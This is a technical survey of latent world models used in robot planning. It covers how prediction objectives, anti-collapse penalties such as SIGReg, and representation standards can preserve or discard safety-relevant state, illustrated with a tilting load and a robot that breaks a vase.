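# Latent world models and safe planning: what predictive training recovers and what it loses

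## What a latent world model is and what safe planning asks of it

A world model is a learned part of an AI system that predicts how the system's surroundings will change, usually in response to the system's own actions. A latent world model predicts changes in a compressed description of the surroundings instead of in raw camera images. Its encoder turns an observation into a vector of numbers, called the latent state or "latent", and its forward model predicts the next latent from the current latent and an action. A search program called a planner can then try out actions in the model before a robot carries out any of them.

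The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that organisms hold working models of the physical world in their minds. The team finds no consensus today on what the term covers, since people apply it to video generators, game simulators and robot controllers. The models useful for planning take an action as input, because a planner has to compare what would happen under different choices.

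Engineers train nearly all latent world models to predict. A planner that must avoid accidents needs a latent state that encodes the dangers, and training for prediction may not produce one. Whether it does is hard to settle, partly because people mean different things when they say a model has "recovered the structure" of its environment.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard setting divides time into steps. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, meaning everything about the present that affects what happens next. The agent, which is the system that acts, receives an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, and takes an action $a_t$. The world then moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, and the agent collects a reward $r_t$, a number that scores the step for the task. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probability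 of the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Its value function gives the total reward to expect from a state when the agent follows that rule:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s\Big].$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a crash 200 steps away has about 13 percent of the weight of a crash now, so an agent that maximizes discounted reward may accept the later crash in exchange for a fairly modest gain now.

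A problem is fully observable if the observation reveals the state, as a chess board nearly does. It is partially observable if the observation leaves out part of the state. For example, a single photograph of a swinging robot arm shows the arm's position but not its speed. The agent then has to work from its history of observations and actions, or from a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states given that history.

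Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing the latent with the state. The state is part of the world and follows its dynamics, while the latent is something a program computes and need not correspond one to one with the state.

### A round of planning, step by step

Write $e$ for the encoder and $f$ for the forward model, with a hat to mark a prediction:

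$$z_t=e(o_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=f(z_t,a_t).$$

Some encoders take several past observations instead of one. Many systems also have a reward head, a small network that predicts $r_t$ from $z_t$ and $a_t$, and some have a value head that predicts the discounted future reward.

The training data are recordings of observations and actions. Whatever chose those actions (a human operator, a script, an earlier version of the agent) is the behavior policy. For a single recorded step, the basic loss is the squared distance between the predicted latent and the latent of what the camera actually saw next:

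$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=\lVert f(e(o_t),a_t)-e(o_{t+1})\rVert^{2}.$$

In a latent world model, the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, whereas in ordinary regression the target is a fixed measurement. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the target easier to predict, in the extreme case by mapping every image to the same vector. Designers guard against this by freezing the encoder or by adding an anti-collapse term such as SIGReg, which pushes the latents toward a standard Gaussian distribution.

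*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model of this kind, with 15 million parameters, from images and actions alone. One of its tasks is Push-T, in which a dot on a flat surface must push a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner encodes the current image as $z_0$ and an image of the goal as $z_g$. It then draws 300 random action sequences, each made of five blocks of five actions. For each sequence, the forward model predicts $\hat z_1$ from $z_0$ and the first block, then $\hat z_2$ from $\hat z_1$ and the second block, and so on up to $\hat z_5$. The planner scores the sequence by the squared distance $\lVert \hat z_5-z_g\rVert^2$, where lower is better.

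The planner keeps the 30 best-scoring sequences, fits a Gaussian distribution to them, draws 300 new ones from that distribution and repeats the cycle up to 30 times. One plan can therefore involve up to 9,000 predicted futures. The agent then carries out the plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

Model predictive control is the engineering term for this loop of planning, acting and replanning. Designers choose how much of a plan the system carries out before it observes again. LeWorldModel runs all 25 planned actions, while V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-arm system of *V-JEPA 2* (2025), runs one action and replans.

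The search just described is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples plans, keeps the best, and samples again around them. A related method, MPPI, keeps all the sampled plans and weights them by cost. Tree search, used in game-playing programs, explores a branching tree of possible moves, focusing mostly on the promising branches. The linear-quadratic regulator applies when the next state is a linear function of state and action and the cost is quadratic. It needs no search because the best action is a precomputed matrix times the state, $a_t=-K_t s_t$.

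CEM isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, and it struggles as the number of action dimensions grows. A more accurate forward model doesn't fix this. In *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, Fu and Ning (2026) added a training term to LeWorldModel that matches the angles between movements in the latent space to the angles between the actions that caused them. With 128 candidate plans per update, success rates rose by up to 20 percentage points. So a latent planner may fail because of its search, even if the latent holds everything the task requires.

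### Three families, by what they learn to predict

Dreamer is the best-known family of agents that learn by reconstructing observations. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 in stages. They first trained an encoder and a decoder to compress and rebuild video frames, then froze the encoder and trained a forward model on its latents. Finally, they trained a policy by reinforcement learning on experience generated by the model. This forward model also predicts latents, but pixel reconstruction determined what those latents encode. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports an ablation of the earlier DreamerV3 that stopped either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the latents. It showed that the agent depends mostly on reconstruction.

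MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), learns a model that predicts only the reward, the value and the move that a tree search would recommend. Its training does not require the latent to match the true state or to hold enough information to reconstruct the board. MuZero still played Go, chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero, which had the rules built in. Extra search helped much less on Atari games, where the benefit leveled off at around 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

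The remaining family predicts future latents. TD-MPC2, from Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, adds losses for reward and value to the latent prediction loss, so it has a foot in MuZero's camp. Its planner uses MPPI and scores a sequence by the predicted rewards within the horizon plus a predicted value for everything after it:

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,\hat r_h+\gamma^{H}\hat Q(\hat z_H,a_H).$$

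Here $\hat Q$ is a learned estimate of the discounted reward that follows a given latent and action. V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel use no reward in training and receive a goal image only when planning begins. LeWorldModel's latent has 192 numbers, while V-JEPA 2-AC represents each frame as a grid of features containing about 360,000 numbers.

Yann LeCun, whose 2022 position paper set out the program behind both systems, argues that reconstructing pixels wastes capacity on lighting and texture. The Shanghai team agrees that perfect pixels shouldn't be the goal, but defends reconstruction as a way to see what a compressed representation has lost.

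None of the three kinds of training objective refers to danger directly, so whether the latent keeps a hazard depends on what else the objective rewards. Reconstruction rewards the encoder for keeping whatever changes the image most, so a thin wire across a doorway, which changes few pixels, may be lost. MuZero's losses preserve a hazard if it affects the rewards, values or recommended moves that the model learns to predict. Latent prediction favors features that are easy to forecast, and much of what else the latent keeps depends on the anti-collapse term or, if the encoder is frozen, on its earlier training.

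### Where the systems stand in 2026

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TD-MPC2 as one of the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but still lists robustness and reliability in deployment as open problems. TD-MPC2's successor, Newt, trains one world model that follows language instructions across hundreds of tasks and robot bodies, according to *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

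Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft after learning only from recorded play. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent succeeded in 0.7 percent of 1,000 one-hour episodes. A person playing inside its world model could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, compared with 5 for the best earlier model. But the simulation stays consistent only over a window of 9.6 seconds, so a monster that left the screen before that window is no longer in the model's input.

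V-JEPA 2-AC learned from less than 62 hours of robot video and then controlled robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It reached a target position in every trial. It picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere in 80 percent of trials, but grasped a box in only 25 percent. Each action took 16 seconds to plan, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

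LeWorldModel plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which learns a forward model on top of a frozen, pretrained image encoder. LeWorldModel did better than DINO-WM on Push-T and slightly worse on a task with a robot arm and a cube. Its planning remains limited to short horizons.

These are success rates at reaching goals. They don't count what the agent touched, spilled or bumped into on the way.

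### Safe planning and the failure set

Safe planning means reaching a goal while never entering a failure set $\mathcal F$, the set of states that the designer has ruled out: a collision, a tipped load, a joint past its limit. For a goal-reaching planner the problem becomes

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}\lVert\hat z_H-z_g\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_t\notin\mathcal F\ \text{ for every } t .$$

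A large negative reward for failure is a weaker requirement than the constraint, which must hold whatever the reward. Other rewards can outweigh the penalty, and discounting shrinks it for later failures.

LeWorldModel was built for other purposes, and its planning falls short of this in two ways. Its cost depends only on the last latent, so a route through $\mathcal F$ scores the same as a detour that ends in the same place. Its forward model also produces only one latent for every five actions, so the rollout omits the moments in between. A designer could fix both problems by checking every step of the rollout and using a finer time scale.

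The harder problem is that the constraint in the formula concerns the true state $s_t$, while the planner has only latents to compute with. Suppose two states produce the same latent, but the same push is harmless in one and disastrous in the other. Every prediction and every cost is a function of the latent, so the planner returns the same plan in both cases. Neither more search nor a penalty on dangerous latents can distinguish the two states, because they share a latent. The planner could treat a latent as dangerous whenever any state that produces it is dangerous, but someone has to know which states those are, and the rule may forbid most useful actions. *V-JEPA 2* makes the general point that the state information in the learned representation limits what a world model can do.

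Maes and colleagues' measurements show how such a gap can arise. On the cube task, they trained small networks, called probes, to estimate physical quantities from single LeWorldModel latents. The estimates of the robot gripper's position had a correlation of 0.998 with the true values, but those of its rotation about the vertical axis had a correlation of only 0.213. The angle was visible in the images, since the same kind of probe reached 0.917 on DINO-WM's features. A weak probe result doesn't prove that the latent lacks the information, but a designer who wanted to forbid certain gripper angles would struggle to enforce that limit using LeWorldModel's latent, even though the system does well at moving the cube.

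Training data make this worse. The Shanghai team notes that the most important events, such as safety-critical failures and rare faults, may never occur in a fixed training set. The Push-T recordings, for instance, are 20,000 episodes of expert play. An encoder trained without failures has no examples from which to learn how they differ from ordinary scenes.

Two well-known proposals for safe AI depend on solving this. In LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the agent searches for actions whose predicted outcomes score low on a cost function, part of which is hard-wired so that training can't alter it. LeCun has since described the safety terms in such a function as guardrails. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a world model, a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves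 that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. This world model need not be latent. The guardrails in one proposal and the proof in the other cover only what the world model represents, so neither protects against a hazard missing from the model.

### Senses of "recovers the structure"

Zhu proposes a broad standard for a good latent, which he calls control sufficiency. A latent meets it if an agent working from the latent can earn as much reward as one working from its full history. A latent can therefore meet the standard while omitting every hazard that the reward leaves out. Narrower claims about latents are easier to test and prove. Researchers make at least six of these, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

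- The latent has not collapsed. In total collapse nearly all observations share one latent. In selective collapse most information survives and some particular quantity disappears, which is harder to notice.
- The latent is self-predictive: together with the action, it suffices to predict the expected reward and the distribution of the next latent. This is a statement about the latent's own future, and the latent may leave out a great deal of the world and still satisfy it.
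- The model is value-equivalent. For a given set of policies, it assigns the same values as the real environment does, whether or not its states resemble the real ones.
- The true variables are identifiable, meaning that every optimum of the training objective recovers them up to some stated ambiguity. The ambiguity matters. As Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, point out, recovery up to a rotation can leave each coordinate of the latent a mixture of several true variables, while recovery variable by variable gives each its own coordinate. They also stress that accurate prediction doesn't in general imply either.
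- The forward model is accurate under new actions, including those that the behavior policy rarely or never took. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner considers only movements of up to about 13 centimeters, because larger ones are relatively unfamiliar to the model.
- The latent is informative about unstable and unsafe conditions. It shows whether the true state lies in the failure set, and it tracks any part of the state that will grow out of control if nobody corrects it. A small, slow wobble may add almost nothing to the prediction error on the day the recording was made, and still be what eventually tips the load.

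## How latent prediction can be satisfied by discarding information

If a constant encoder gives every image the latent $c$, and the forward model always returns $c$ too, the prediction loss is

$$\lVert f(e(o_t),a_t)-e(o_{t+1})\rVert^2=\lVert c-c\rVert^2=0$$

at every step of every recording. The loss can't go lower, yet the latent contains nothing about the world. So a low prediction loss, taken alone, is no evidence that a model has learned anything.

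Moving only partway toward this solution can also lower the loss. If every latent shrinks to half its size and the forward model rescales to match, the loss falls to a quarter of its value, although no forecast has improved. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, compare latent prediction with the usual way of learning a value function, in which an agent also trains an estimate against its own later estimate. Unlike the target in latent prediction, the value function's target includes the observed reward, which ties the estimate to the environment.

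Total collapse of this kind is easy to spot because the latents have almost no variance. Latents can also vary along only a few directions, as when 192 numbers all rise and fall together. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) call this dimensional collapse in *LeJEPA*. Selective collapse is harder to detect because latents can use every dimension and still omit a particular quantity.

### Anchoring the latent to images or rewards

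A constant encoder has a high reconstruction loss, because the best its decoder can do is output the average image for every input. Exact reconstruction would require different images to have different latents. In practice reconstruction is only approximate, so different images can still share a latent, and reconstructing a single frame doesn't require the latent to contain speeds.

Predicting observations also has a drawback when much of what the agent observes is irrelevant. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) added between 16 and 256 dimensions of random noise to the observations of simulated robots. As they added more noise, the performance of agents that learned to predict the next observation fell much faster than that of agents that learned to predict the next latent.

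A reward head rules out the constant encoder when the same action leads to different expected rewards in different states. But if the reward is zero throughout the data, a constant latent predicts it perfectly, so the reward head offers no protection. Value prediction has the same weakness. Ni and colleagues trained an agent on values alone in 20 small grid-world puzzles that give a reward only on completion, and its latents lost rank, meaning they varied in fewer independent directions.

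Besides freezing the encoder, designers can train the latents to reveal which action the agent took, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *Delta-JEPA*.

### Stop-gradient and moving-average targets

A stop-gradient treats the target, which also comes from the encoder, as fixed during each update, so the update only moves the prediction toward the target. Moving-average methods do this too, but they compute the target with a copy of the encoder whose weights slowly follow the original's. An encoder that gives every input the same representation still has zero loss under both methods, so any protection against learning such an encoder has to come from the path that training takes.

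Tang and colleagues worked out that path for a linear model. They take a finite set of $n$ states and a fixed policy, so that actions drop out. Let $M$ be the transition matrix, whose entry $M_{xy}$ is the probability of moving from state $x$ to state $y$. Each state is a vector with a single 1 in it. The encoder is an $n\times k$ matrix $\Phi$, the latent of $x$ is $\Phi^\top x$, and each column of $\Phi$ lists the values of one latent coordinate across all the states. The forward model is a $k\times k$ matrix $P$. The loss is

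$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P^\top\Phi^\top x-\mathrm{sg}(\Phi^\top y)\rVert^2,$$

where $y$ is the next state and sg marks the stop-gradient.

The idealization has two parts. The encoder changes continuously, as if the learning rate were infinitely small, and at every moment $P$ is the best possible forward model for the current encoder. Write $G$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $\Phi P$, holding the target fixed. The proof takes four lines:

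1. Since $P$ is optimal, the derivative of the loss with respect to $P$ is zero, which gives $\Phi^\top G=0$.
2. With the target held fixed, gradient descent changes the encoder at the rate $\dot\Phi=-GP^\top$.
3. Multiplying by $\Phi^\top$ gives $\Phi^\top\dot\Phi=-\Phi^\top G P^\top=0$.
4. Therefore $\frac{d}{dt}(\Phi^\top\Phi)=\dot\Phi^\top\Phi+\Phi^\top\dot\Phi=0$.

The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$, which Tang and colleagues call the covariance of the representation, contains the squared length of each column of $\Phi$ and the inner product of each pair of columns. Since this matrix never changes, the columns can only rotate together, so none can shrink to zero and two that start out different can't merge. If the gradient also flowed through the target, the second line would gain an extra term and the argument would fail.

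A further result describes where the rotation leads. It assumes that the columns start out orthonormal (at right angles and of length one), that every state is equally likely as a starting point, and that $M$ is symmetric. During training, the quantity

$$\operatorname{Tr}\big[(\Phi^\top M\Phi)^\top(\Phi^\top M\Phi)\big]$$

then never decreases. It is largest when the columns span the $k$ eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. An eigenvector here is a pattern of values across the states that one time step multiplies, on average, by its eigenvalue. Patterns that persist have large eigenvalues, while a quantity that the world redraws at random at each step has an eigenvalue of zero. Latent prediction in this setting resembles principal component analysis of the transition matrix, and it favors whatever carries over from one step to the next.

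Preserving $\Phi^\top\Phi$ doesn't prevent a one-dimensional latent from becoming constant, because this "covariance" isn't measured around the mean. Every transition matrix has an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 that assigns the same value to all states, so such a latent can reach the optimum by becoming constant while $\Phi^\top\Phi$ stays unchanged. With more dimensions, orthogonality forces the columns other than the constant one to vary across states.

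Symmetry is also a strong assumption, because it requires a move from $x$ to $y$ to be as likely as the reverse. This excludes irreversible events, such as a glass breaking. Tang and colleagues give a three-state example without symmetry in which training barely improves the trace quantity. Even with symmetry, training can stall at a mixture of eigenvectors. Still, across 100 randomly generated environments, the trace quantity usually rose well above its starting value, including in the asymmetric ones.

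Real training takes finite steps. When Tang and colleagues started two columns at right angles and tried learning rates from 0.01 to 10, larger rates left the columns more closely aligned. They describe this as partial collapse, though the representation still captured spectral information about the transitions. Adding noise to the optimal forward model, or letting the gradient flow through the target, also made the columns more closely aligned.

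Ni and colleagues extend the conservation result to partial observability. Their encoder is a linear function of a fixed number of recent observations and actions, and their forward model is linear in the latent and the action. With either a plain stop-gradient or a moving-average target, continuous-time training preserves $\Phi^\top\Phi$ as long as the forward model stays at a stationary point of the loss, so an encoder that starts with full rank keeps it. They also prove that, with stop-gradient targets, a latent that correctly predicts the expected next latent is a stationary point of training even when the environment is stochastic. This is not guaranteed when gradients flow through the target.

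Their experiments with neural networks only partly match the theorem. On simulated walking robots with 50-dimensional latents, letting gradients flow through the targets led to low-rank latents and lower returns, and stop-gradients reduced the damage. On the grid-world puzzles, moving-average targets preserved rank but plain stop-gradient targets lost some of it, although the linear theorem covers both. Each puzzle history contained 9,240 numbers, and the latent's rank was at most 128. Even if the theorem held exactly there, it would determine only how many independent combinations of those numbers the latent keeps, not which ones.

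### Penalties on variance and covariance

Maes and colleagues object that stop-gradients and moving averages do not, in general, minimize any well-defined objective. The alternative is to add a loss term that penalizes collapse.

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, did this for image encoders, training them to give similar latents to two distorted versions of a photograph. For a batch of latents with $d$ coordinates, they add two penalties:

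$$v=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\!\big(0,\;1-\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\,\big),\qquad c=\frac1d\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2 .$$

Here $z^j$ is the $j$-th coordinate, $C$ is the covariance matrix of the batch and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The variance penalty $v$ is positive whenever a coordinate's standard deviation falls noticeably below 1, so it rules out the constant encoder. Bardes and colleagues use the standard deviation because the gradient of the variance shrinks toward zero as the latents approach a single point, which is when the gradient is most needed. The covariance penalty $c$ rules out coordinates that duplicate one another.

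PLDM, a world model that learns from pixels, builds on these variance and covariance penalties, but its objective has seven terms to balance. Redundant coordinates can also satisfy the penalties, because zero covariance excludes only linear dependence. For example, if $z^1$ is a standard Gaussian and $z^2=\big((z^1)^2-1\big)/\sqrt2$, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is zero. Both penalties are then essentially satisfied, but $z^2$ adds no information because $z^1$ determines it.

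*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (Arnez and Gomez-Villa, 2026) explains that VICReg in effect raises an upper bound on the entropy of the latents. Entropy here measures how widely the latents spread over the available space, and it can stay the same while the bound rises.

### SIGReg

SIGReg closes this loophole by specifying the entire distribution of the latents. Checking directly whether a cloud of points in 192 dimensions is Gaussian is difficult, so Balestriero and LeCun reduce the problem to many one-dimensional checks. The program draws random directions and projects the batch of latents onto each one, which yields a list of ordinary numbers $h_1,\dots,h_N$ per direction. It compares each list with a standard Gaussian using the Epps–Pulley statistic,

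$$T=N\int\Big|\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{ith_j}-e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 w(t)\,dt,$$

and averages the results over the directions. The sum inside the integral is the characteristic function of the data, which encodes a distribution completely, $e^{-t^2/2}$ is that of a standard Gaussian, and $w$ is a weight. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the projections match in every direction, the whole distribution matches. In the example above, the projection onto $z^2$ is strongly skewed, so the statistic exposes it.

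Balestriero and LeCun considered matching a list of moments (mean, variance, skewness and so on) but rejected it because no finite list determines a distribution and the higher moments make gradients unstable. The gradients of the Epps–Pulley statistic stay bounded. They also draw new directions at every training step, and as few as 16 new directions per step gave a better match than thousands of fixed ones. LeWorldModel uses 1,024 directions, though Maes and colleagues found that the number made little difference.

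The Gaussian target comes from a separate argument. Balestriero and LeCun prove that when we don't know what someone will later read from the latents, spreading them evenly in all directions minimizes the worst-case error of simple readouts. This argument gives no extra weight to hazards.

Total and dimensional collapse are both impossible when the full distribution is exactly a standard Gaussian, but in practice the latents fall somewhat short of this. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) reports that adding SIGReg to I-JEPA, an image model with a moving-average target, raised the effective rank (roughly the number of dimensions in use) from 107 to 186. The moving average alone had therefore left much of the latent space unused. But *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) shows that the SIGReg penalty can be small even when the latents are far from an isotropic Gaussian. According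 to *QQWorld* (2026), SIGReg's corrective gradients also vanish quickly for latents far out in the tails. VISReg, a variant that *VIScore* (2026) examines, penalizes errors of center, scale and shape separately, so that it still provides a corrective gradient when the latents are close to collapse.

### A Gaussian latent with a variable missing

Better enforcement of the Gaussian would not prevent selective collapse. Consider a cart that carries a load on a tilting platform. Let $w$ be the cart's position and $u$ the load's tilt, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 in the recordings. One motor action, $a^1$, moves the cart and another, $a^2$, moves the platform. Both actions are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and

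$$w_{t+1}=0.8\,w_t+0.6\,a^1_t,\qquad u_{t+1}=0.8\,u_t+0.6\,a^2_t .$$

If $w$ and $u$ start out as independent standard Gaussians they remain so, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$.

Suppose the latent has one dimension and equals the position, $z=w$. The forward model $f(z,a)=0.8z+0.6a^1$ predicts it without error, and the latent is exactly Gaussian, so both terms of the training loss are at their minimum even though the latent discards the tilt. Setting $z=u$, or any mixture $z=w\cos\theta+u\sin\theta$, would reach the same minimum.

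Now suppose that a rough floor jolts the load, so that the tilt follows

$$u_{t+1}=0.8\,u_t+0.5\,a^2_t+\sqrt{0.11}\,\varepsilon_t$$

with $\varepsilon_t$ a standard Gaussian that nobody can predict. The variance of $u$ is still 1. The lowest prediction loss for the mixture is now $0.11\sin^2\theta$, so any trace of the tilt in the latent raises the loss, and training drives the encoder toward the position alone. The unpredictability that makes the tilt dangerous is also what removes it from the latent.

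With a second latent dimension, a linear encoder could produce a two-dimensional standard Gaussian only by keeping both position and tilt, up to a rotation. But real images vary in more than two ways. Suppose room brightness differs between recordings but stays fixed within each, and is also scaled to a standard Gaussian. A latent made of position and brightness is then Gaussian and perfectly predictable, but it again discards the tilt.

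Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version for linear systems in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*. They construct cases in which the prediction loss and SIGReg both reach their minimum even though the encoder omits an entire block of the state. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) makes the same point about nonlinear encoders: SIGReg constrains the overall distribution of the latents, but different observations can still receive the same latent.

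Anti-collapse terms determine how much a latent varies, but not what it varies with. The position-and-brightness model has zero prediction error, full rank and an ideal SIGReg score, yet it assigns the same latent to a level load and to one about to tip over.

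## Which distinctions between states a latent must keep

Merging a level load with a tipping one is a serious fault, but every encoder must merge some states to compress anything. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019) note in *DeepMDP* that an Atari game frame has 33,600 pixel values, while the positions and velocities of three objects are enough to play Pong.

The purpose of a latent determines which states its encoder may merge. Ni and colleagues compare the proposed standards for merging and show that the main ones are ordered by strictness, so a latent that meets a stricter standard also meets the looser ones.

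### Three standards

Here $h$ is the agent's history of observations and actions (the current state is enough in a fully observable problem), $z=e(h)$ is the latent computed from $h$, and a prime marks the next time step. $Q^*(h,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards.

A latent preserves optimal values if histories that share a latent also share their values:

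$$e(h_1)=e(h_2)\;\Rightarrow\;Q^*(h_1,a)=Q^*(h_2,a)\quad\text{for every } a.$$

This is the loosest of the three standards. It is enough to act optimally, since the best action is the one with the highest $Q^*$.

A self-predictive latent meets two conditions, reward prediction and next-latent prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid h,a]=R_z(e(h),a),\qquad P(z'\mid h,a)=P_z(z'\mid e(h),a).$$

Once we know the latent and the action, the rest of the history doesn't improve either forecast. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) call such a latent an information state in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their examples, a machine wears out gradually and its owner sees its condition only at inspections. The condition at the last inspection and the time since then form a self-predictive latent, so the owner can discard the rest of the maintenance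 record.

An observation-predictive latent also predicts the expected reward, but it has to forecast the next observation instead of only the next latent, and it must allow step-by-step updating:

$$P(o'\mid h,a)=P_o(o'\mid e(h),a),\qquad e(h')=\psi(e(h),a,o').$$

A belief over the possible states meets this standard. The updating condition on the right matters in partially observable problems, where a latent that doesn't satisfy it can predict the next observation perfectly and still fail to predict the one after that.

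Ni and colleagues also sort existing agents by the standard their encoders would meet if training succeeded completely. TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, would learn a self-predictive latent. Agents that reconstruct observations from a belief-like latent would learn an observation-predictive one. MuZero's training would ensure that the latent predicts optimal values and rewards, but not that it predicts the next latent. LeWorldModel doesn't fit in this hierarchy because it uses no reward and, of these conditions, trains only for next-latent prediction.

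### Why the standards nest

An observation-predictive latent is self-predictive because the next latent is a function $\psi$ of the current latent, the action and the new observation. The probabilities of the new observation depend only on the current latent and the action, so the probabilities of the next latent also depend only on those two.

The proof that a self-predictive latent preserves optimal values works backward from the last step. There $Q^*$ is just the expected reward, which depends only on the latent and the action. Now suppose that the optimal value at time $t+1$ is some function $V$ of the latent $z_{t+1}$. Then

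$$Q^*(h_t,a)=\mathbb{E}[r_t\mid h_t,a]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(z_{t+1})\mid h_t,a],$$

and both terms on the right depend on the history only through $e(h_t)$. Taking the best action gives the optimal value at time $t$, again as a function of the latent, and the argument repeats. Subramanian and colleagues extend it to tasks that never end by letting the horizon grow, since discounting shrinks whatever lies beyond the horizon toward zero.

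Neither converse holds. For example, a latent can preserve optimal values without being self-predictive. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and there is only one action. State A gives a reward of 0.9 and the task ends. State B gives no reward and leads to state C, which gives a reward of 1 before the task ends. A and B are both worth 0.9, so an encoder may merge them and still preserve optimal values. But the merged latent doesn't determine whether the next reward is 0.9 or 0, or whether C comes next. It is enough for ranking actions by value, but not for checking every moment of a plan for danger, which requires predicting what happens next.

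The other two standards differ on whether a latent must include a wall-mounted television that shows random pictures. If the television doesn't affect the robot or its reward, a latent that omits it can be self-predictive, but it can't predict the next camera image.

Ni and colleagues add a less obvious result. If a latent satisfies next-latent prediction, and a function $Q(z,a)$ of that latent gives the correct optimal values, then the latent also satisfies reward prediction, even if nobody trained a reward head. The proof constructs the reward from the other two ingredients:

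$$R_z(z,a)=Q(z,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim P_z(\cdot\mid z,a)}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(z',a')\Big].$$

The true expected reward obeys the same equation with $Q^*$ and true histories in place of $Q$ and latents. The first terms of the two equations agree because $Q$ is correct, and the second terms agree because the model predicts the correct distribution over the next latent. The merged latent for A and B doesn't contradict this, because that latent doesn't satisfy next-latent prediction.

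The result also holds approximately. If $Q$ is off by at most $\alpha$ and the next-latent distribution by at most $\delta$, the constructed reward is off by at most

$$(1+\gamma)\alpha+\frac{\gamma L_r\,\delta}{1-\gamma L_p},$$

where $L_r$ and $L_p$ limit how fast the model's rewards and transitions change between neighboring latents, and $\gamma L_p$ must be below 1. This is the justification for a simple recipe: train a value function, and add next-latent prediction as the only extra loss.

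Many latent world models are trained with squared error. In a random environment, this trains them to predict only the average next latent, but the definition requires the whole distribution. Suppose one action keeps a robot in the middle of a narrow bridge, and another throws it to the left or right edge with equal probability. The average next position is the middle of the bridge in both cases, so a forward model that predicts only averages makes the same forecast for both actions.

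### The robot and the vase

A robot must cross a room from a start square S to a goal square G. The short route takes two moves and passes through square V, which holds a vase. Entering V breaks the vase permanently. The detour takes four moves, through D1, D2 and D3, and the robot can also step back along it. The state is the pair $(p,v)$, where $p$ is the robot's position and $v$ records whether the vase is intact or broken. The move into G earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, every other move earns 0, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$.

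Suppose the encoder keeps only the position, $e(p,v)=p$. The reward and the next position depend only on the current position and the move, so both self-prediction conditions hold exactly for every state and action. Planning with this latent therefore finds the optimal plan for the reward as written. In that plan the robot walks through the vase, because the short route earns its reward on the second move and is worth 0.9 at the start, while the detour is worth $0.9^3=0.729$.

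No part of this system has malfunctioned, so more data, a larger network or a longer search would produce the same plan. An observation-predictive latent would have to include the vase, because the next camera image shows whether it is intact or broken. The planner would still choose the short route, because the reward does not penalize breaking the vase.

An early version of Subramanian and colleagues' *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a class of problems called "MDP with irrelevant components", in which the state has two parts. The second part affects neither the reward nor how the first part evolves, so the first part alone is an information state. In this room, the vase is the irrelevant component.

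Part of the robot's own position can also be irrelevant in this sense. In another of the paper's examples, the problem is symmetric about zero, so the latent can keep only the distance from the center and drop the sign. If bystanders stand only on the left, and neither the reward nor the recorded motion reflects their presence, such a latent doesn't encode which side the robot is on.

Self-prediction permits these omissions but doesn't require them, since an encoder that keeps everything is also self-predictive. Trained encoders do make them, however. Gelada and colleagues built a small world in which an agent earns reward for running clockwise around a ring-shaped track, and trained a latent to predict the reward and the next latent. With one track, the latent recovered the agent's coordinates from the images. They then drew four identical tracks and placed the agent on one at random, with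 no way to switch. The resulting latent was almost the same whichever track the agent was on. That is right for the task, but if a person were standing beside one of the tracks, a planner using this latent would lack the information needed to take extra care on that track.

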